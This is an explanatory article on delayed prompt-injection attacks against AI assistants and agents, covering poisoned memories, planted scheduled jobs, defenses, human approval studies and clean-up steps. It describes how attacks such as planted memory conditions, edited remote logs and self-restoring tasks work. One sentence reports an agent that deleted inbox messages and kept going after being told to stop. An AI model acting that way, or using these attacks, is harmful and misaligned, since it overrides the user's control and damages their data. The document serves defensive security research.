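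On AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded with any of three older models. Most of those attacks act quickly. A harder set included delayed triggers, poisoned memories and instructions spread over several sources. In that set, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and protection weakened as the delay grew. The software also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs. In a trial on OpenClaw, it raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and 2 of 60 harmless ones. Harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long with the software as without it.

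Unlike with labels, an irrelevant email causes no trouble, because the agent carries on if the proposed action stays the same without it. The weakness is false facts. Of 19 working attacks designed to defeat AgentSentry, two got through, and both presented a false recipient as ordinary information. The health check is similar. Its email gives no orders, so step 2 may find nothing, and the job would then go ahead with the attacker's address.

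### When one email makes every action suspect

The main objection to Maloyan and Namiot's gate is that it treats everything in the context as a cause of every later action. If Nadia asks the assistant to summarize the newsletter, every message she asks it to send later in that session needs her approval, even a birthday greeting to her sister.

Memory makes it worse. A note saved in that session inherits the newsletter's label, and if the software loads the note at the start of every session, each new session begins with the label already present. Approving an action doesn't clean the note, because the approval covers only that action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in five saves a note influenced by a stranger's text. The chance that the memory is still free of untrusted labels after ten sessions is

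0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

From then on, the gate requires approval for nearly every action, and the request for the health check looks like all the others. People who receive that many requests tend to stop reading them.

Some evidence supports the objection. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, describes session-wide labels as sound but unusable, because a single web excerpt would put most of the session's memory out of reach. When Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text, a rule that judged the whole context allowed none of them.

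One reply is that the gate restricts only consequential actions. Nadia can still ask questions, read summaries and have letters drafted. This works well for an assistant that mostly does research, but less well for one whose job is to answer email.

Labeling each value instead of the whole context is more promising. In Nadia's grocery order, the shop, the delivery address and most of the food come from her, and only the rhubarb comes from the newsletter, so the software could ask about the rhubarb alone. In the same 13 cases, which were also scripted, checking each value separately recovered nine of the actions and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. For example, where a trusted bill gave the right recipient, the software used that recipient instead of the attacker's.

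The guarantee is weaker, however, because a stranger's text can influence a choice without supplying any value. For example, it might persuade the agent to pick the worse of two suppliers on the owner's list. A check on the supplier's name would find only the owner's label, but the union rule covers this kind of influence. *AgentKernel* labels individual memories and acknowledges a related risk, that an attacker may write text designed to obscure which source supports which memory. It keeps a separate list of permitted operations as a further safeguard.

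*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a model judge the evidence for each argument of a proposed action. The system divides every incoming text into passages, marks those with no legitimate support, and traces each argument back to the passages behind it. It allows the action if the unmarked passages justify it and the action stays within the user's task. In tests on requests that leave the details to a document, such as paying the latest electricity bill, attack success fell from 28.8 to 3.8 percent. The agent still completed 87.5 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 92.5 percent without the defense. An attacker who knew the whole design raised the success rate only to 5.9 percent. But ARGUS starts a new record in each session, so it would have no record of where a note recalled weeks later came from.

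A fixed procedure can also remove labels. *SafeFlow* (2026) keeps a restriction in place until a written release rule applies, whatever explanation the model gives. Louck's two independent confirmations work similarly, and without them the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 96 to 77 percent. This approach works for bank accounts, which can be confirmed against a register, but no register lists what Nadia serves to guests or where a health report should go.

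*APEX* (2026) uses a contract instead of labels. It writes the contract from the user's task before the agent reads anything untrusted, specifying which actions the task permits and where each argument may come from. It then checks every action against the contract. Because the contract is complete before the agent reads any email, one email can't make every later action suspect. No attack succeeded on five of the six test suites, and 0.56 percent of attacks succeeded on the sixth.

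Two kinds of deferred action remain difficult to stop with a contract based on the user's request. The first is an action started by a timer. There is no new request from the user, so the contract would have to come from a stored task, which an attacker may have written. The second is the health check, where the owner has told the agent to follow the email. *APEX* excludes harm that the user's own task permits, and a contract faithful to the owner's request would allow the address. Maloyan and Namiot's gate stops the job, but only by asking the owner about it.

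## What can approval, review and clean-up by people achieve?

Maloyan and Namiot's gate is one of several defenses that end by asking a person for approval. Vendors also expect users to notice and delete false memories. How well either approach protects users depends on what the software shows them and when.

### Asking early or asking late

Nadia's assistant could ask her on 2 March whether to save the note, or on 16 April whether to place the order.

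If the assistant asks on 2 March whether to remember that she serves rhubarb, she has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, because she has just opened the newsletter and knows what she serves to guests. But the note looks harmless, and the question doesn't mention a future order. On 16 April she can see exactly what the assistant is about to buy, but not that a newsletter she deleted weeks ago is the reason for the rhubarb.

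Asking the user early works best for facts about the user, and less well for a colleague's new email address, which the user may be unable to check without calling the colleague.

After his attack on Gemini's memory, Rehberger recommended that Google require explicit confirmation before saving any memory. Users would then have to answer many questions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT saved 96 percent of memory entries without a command from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) put the share at 95.36 percent of 7,051 updates. At that rate, for each memory users asked for, they would be questioned about roughly 20 that they didn't. Nassi and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would stop the assistant from updating its saved information after a tool has brought in outside data.

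Asking for approval when a job is first scheduled has the advantage that somebody is there to answer. A job that asked every half hour would produce 48 questions a day, many of them at night. But early approval is reliable only to the extent that the job's instructions stay fixed. In Terra Security's attack, the owner accepted a maintenance routine that took its changes from a log on the internet, and the researchers edited the log afterwards. It makes sense to ask once about a job with fixed instructions, then again before it does something irreversible, such as sending a file to a new address.

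### A "yes" to a different question

A "yes" typed in the chat is poor evidence of consent. When Gemini offered to tell Rehberger more about Einstein, even answering "no" would have met the planted condition for saving the false memories.

The attack worked because the model both wrote the question and interpreted the answer. A safer design has the software write the question from the pending tool call and accept an answer only through a button attached to that call, not from a "yes" typed in the chat.

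The confirmation question also has to describe the action. In an example from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events before asking for confirmation, so the user can see what they will lose.

Refusing an agent's requests has problems too. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

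### How often people approve the wrong thing

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they read what they are shown.

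Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

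Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, while a deferred action can look like a grocery order, so I expect people to catch fewer deferred actions.

Auto mode has difficulty with deferred attacks because it checks whether an action fits what the user wants, and the owner does want the health check. Its separate rule against sending private data outside might still stop the job, but Anthropic's published results don't cover such a case.

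People without software backgrounds do somewhat better, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve each action let through about 40 percent of the seven. Another group, who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, let through about 60 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The agent overreached without an attacker in this study, and some of the extra actions may have looked helpful.

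Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Better approval prompts help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose danger could lie in an earlier step, as it does in a deferred attack. In its main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, made 12 decisions each.

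| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

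Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The gain from linking the history is uncertain, with an adjusted improvement of 7.9 points and a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, 7 of 30 harmful requests got through with each of the fuller prompts.

Half the requests in this study were harmful, far more than anyone would see in normal use, and people who rarely see an attack are likely to pay less attention. Reading 50 prompts a day at 33 seconds each would also take almost half an hour.

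Asking both early and late helps less than one might hope. If a person caught 13.6 percent of bad requests each time, and the two chances were independent, they would catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25 percent.

The true figure could be lower, because someone who has approved a note may later take it for their own wish.

### Google's layers

Google's June 2025 account lists five defenses for Gemini beyond the training of the model itself:

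- classifiers that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files
- reminders to the model, placed around the content, to stick to the user's task
- removal of outside images and suspicious links
- confirmation by the user for risky actions
- notices telling users that Google has blocked an attack.

Only the last two involve the user. In its full reply to the calendar study, which Nassi and colleagues reproduce, Google said it had broadly introduced confirmations for risky operations that involve Workspace data, several apps or device control, but it did not list saving a memory among them.

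Nassi and colleagues estimated how much a set of defenses could reduce the risk. The set differed somewhat from Google's and included isolating agents from each other and comparing the assistant's behavior with and without the outside text. They assumed, rather than tested, that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors and months of preparation, and they rescored the six likelihood factors as 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. The average is about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and move those with a critical impact, such as opening the windows, from medium risk back to high.

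Researchers later got past Google's actual defenses. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described another calendar attack, found by Miggo Security. Google has since fixed the flaw. Rehberger's announcement through a Google Home speaker followed in March.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that, by April 2026, controlled user confirmations and rules on which tools may follow one another. Google can change these rules quickly without retraining a model. That makes it easier to respond to a known attack, but somebody has to discover the attack first.

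### Notices, memory pages and temporary chats

A notice that the assistant has saved a memory helps only if the user reads it and finds it odd. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised, in some cases through its memory. Only 8.6 percent noticed a problem. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because a warning looked like a sign of openness. Warnings worked when they interrupted people and gave them something quick to check. For Nadia, the thing to check might be a link to the newsletter, shown next to the proposed note.

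ChatGPT's move to background memory has made review harder. Its older saved memories form a list, so a user can find one false entry and delete it. The newer system shows a summary, which OpenAI acknowledges may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. In the OpenAI forum post *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune objected that users can no longer see exactly what ChatGPT remembers or manage it item by item. An OpenAI staff member replied that the summary was not meant to replace the list. As of October 2026, users who have the option can still switch back to the list.

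ChatGPT may also show "Sources" under a reply, with links to the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to it. This is close to what Nadia would need on 16 April, but OpenAI warns that the sources may be incomplete.

Google has moved Gemini's list from the "Saved info" page to the "Personal context" page (9to5Google, 2025), where users can view, edit and delete each entry. Gemini usually labels replies that draw on saved information, but the label is sometimes wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

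Temporary chats prevent the problem rather than reveal it. In ChatGPT, they never create or update memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a normal chat that memory can draw on. Gemini also has temporary chats, and since June 2026 employers have been able to decide whether their staff may use them (Google, *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations*, 2026).

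A temporary chat is a good place to open a stranger's document, but the user has to suspect the document before opening it. A temporary chat also doesn't stop an injected instruction that is triggered when the user says "thanks" later in the same conversation, if the assistant can use tools there.

### Removing a planted memory

Deleting the conversation that planted a memory can leave the memory in place. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* lists the content created in a chat and the related activity among the things deleted with it, but does not list saved information.

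Deleting only the memory may not be enough either. ChatGPT can draw on old chats, uploaded files and connected apps, so the attacker's text could enter memory again from any of them. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

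A careful user would therefore first turn memory off and save a copy of the suspicious chat as evidence. They would then delete the memory, the chat and any file that contained the text, and disconnect the app or delete the email that the text came from. After that, they would turn memory on again and check what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI notes that deletions may not take effect immediately.

### Removing a planted job

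An agent on the owner's computer is harder to clean, because one planted part can restore another. In Zenity Labs' attack, the Windows task would soon undo any repair to the agent's identity file. The file made the agent fetch the attacker's instructions, which could include recreating the task. Removing the parts one at a time while the others are running may therefore never get rid of them all.

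The order of removal follows from which parts can recreate which.

1. Stop the agent, its own scheduler and any suspicious task in the operating system. Stopping the agent alone would leave the Windows task running.
2. Cancel the agent's passwords and access keys from another device, since the attacker may have copies.
3. Copy the logs, conversations, memory files and list of jobs before deleting anything.
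4. Delete planted jobs, unknown chat accounts and suspicious add-ons, all of which can write to the agent's files.
5. Restore the identity and task files from a clean copy. Remove the planted memory and any notes the agent made while obeying it.
6. Delete the email or document that started the attack, or keep it where the agent can't read it.
7. Issue new passwords and keys, then restart the agent with fewer permissions.

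The two steps with passwords are separate because, if the owner gave the agent new passwords before cleaning it, a planted instruction could send those to the attacker as well.

This order assumes that the attacker has changed only the agent and its jobs. Zenity Labs went on to install Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, which runs without the agent. After an attack like that, the owner should reinstall the whole machine.

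### Noticing the next one

In Embrace The Red's post on hijacked OpenClaw agents, Rehberger advises monitoring files for changes, logging prompts, having a switch that disables agents at once, and being able to replace their credentials, ideally automatically.

Change monitoring compares a file with an approved version. It suits an identity file or a list of jobs, which should rarely change. It is much less useful for a memory file that the agent rewrites every day, because one false sentence would be hard to spot among many legitimate changes.

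Logs need to include what the model read, not only what it did. A record of Nadia's order would show two kilos of rhubarb but not the newsletter the model had read. Logs also have to be kept for longer than the attack waits. The note in Nadia's case waited 45 days, so if the software deleted log entries after 30, the record of the planting would be gone. An agent that can edit its own files shouldn't be able to edit these logs.

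The stop switch has to work without the model's cooperation, for example by ending the program or cutting off its access. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A message asking an agent to stop is more text in its context, and the model may not follow it.

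Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a way to reverse it afterwards. A user can close a window the assistant opened, but can't take back an email someone has read. The researchers left the countdown out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for preventing the attack, and most users are not security experts.

### How serious is a false memory?

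Vendors and researchers have disagreed about which of these attacks count as security problems. OpenAI treated the false memories Rehberger planted as a model safety issue. Google rated his attack on Gemini's memory low in likelihood and impact, but did not rule out a fix. It had earlier marked HiddenLayer's report of injections against Gemini for Workspace "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

There is a reasonable case for these ratings. The victim has to open the attacker's document and then keep talking to the chatbot. The Gemini attack only planted a memory that the user was 102 years old, and the user could see both the planted condition and the notice, and could delete the memory.

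Rehberger replied that even a rare attack can matter a great deal to the person it hits, because the false information may influence later conversations.

The low likelihood rating is harder to defend. The attack needs the user to ask for a summary and answer a question, which is what people use assistants for. In *Hidden in Memory*, attacks that had worked in the laboratory nearly always worked on the public version of ChatGPT too. And if few people notice when an agent is compromised, a visible notification shouldn't lower the rating by much. However, none of this evidence measures how often criminals try the attack, which Google may have had in mind.

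Google's critics partly supported its view of the impact. Nassi and colleagues rated the same memory attack as very likely but negligible in impact, which made it a low risk overall. Their scale gives disinformation as an example of a minor impact, and a minor rating would have made the attack a medium risk.

A low impact rating is fair for planting a false age in memory, but the flaw let an attacker choose what to store. A month after reporting the false memories to OpenAI, Rehberger reported that the same weakness could also be used to leak whole conversations. A rating based on the first demonstration was out of date within weeks, and it would need revising again whenever the vendor gave the assistant a new tool.
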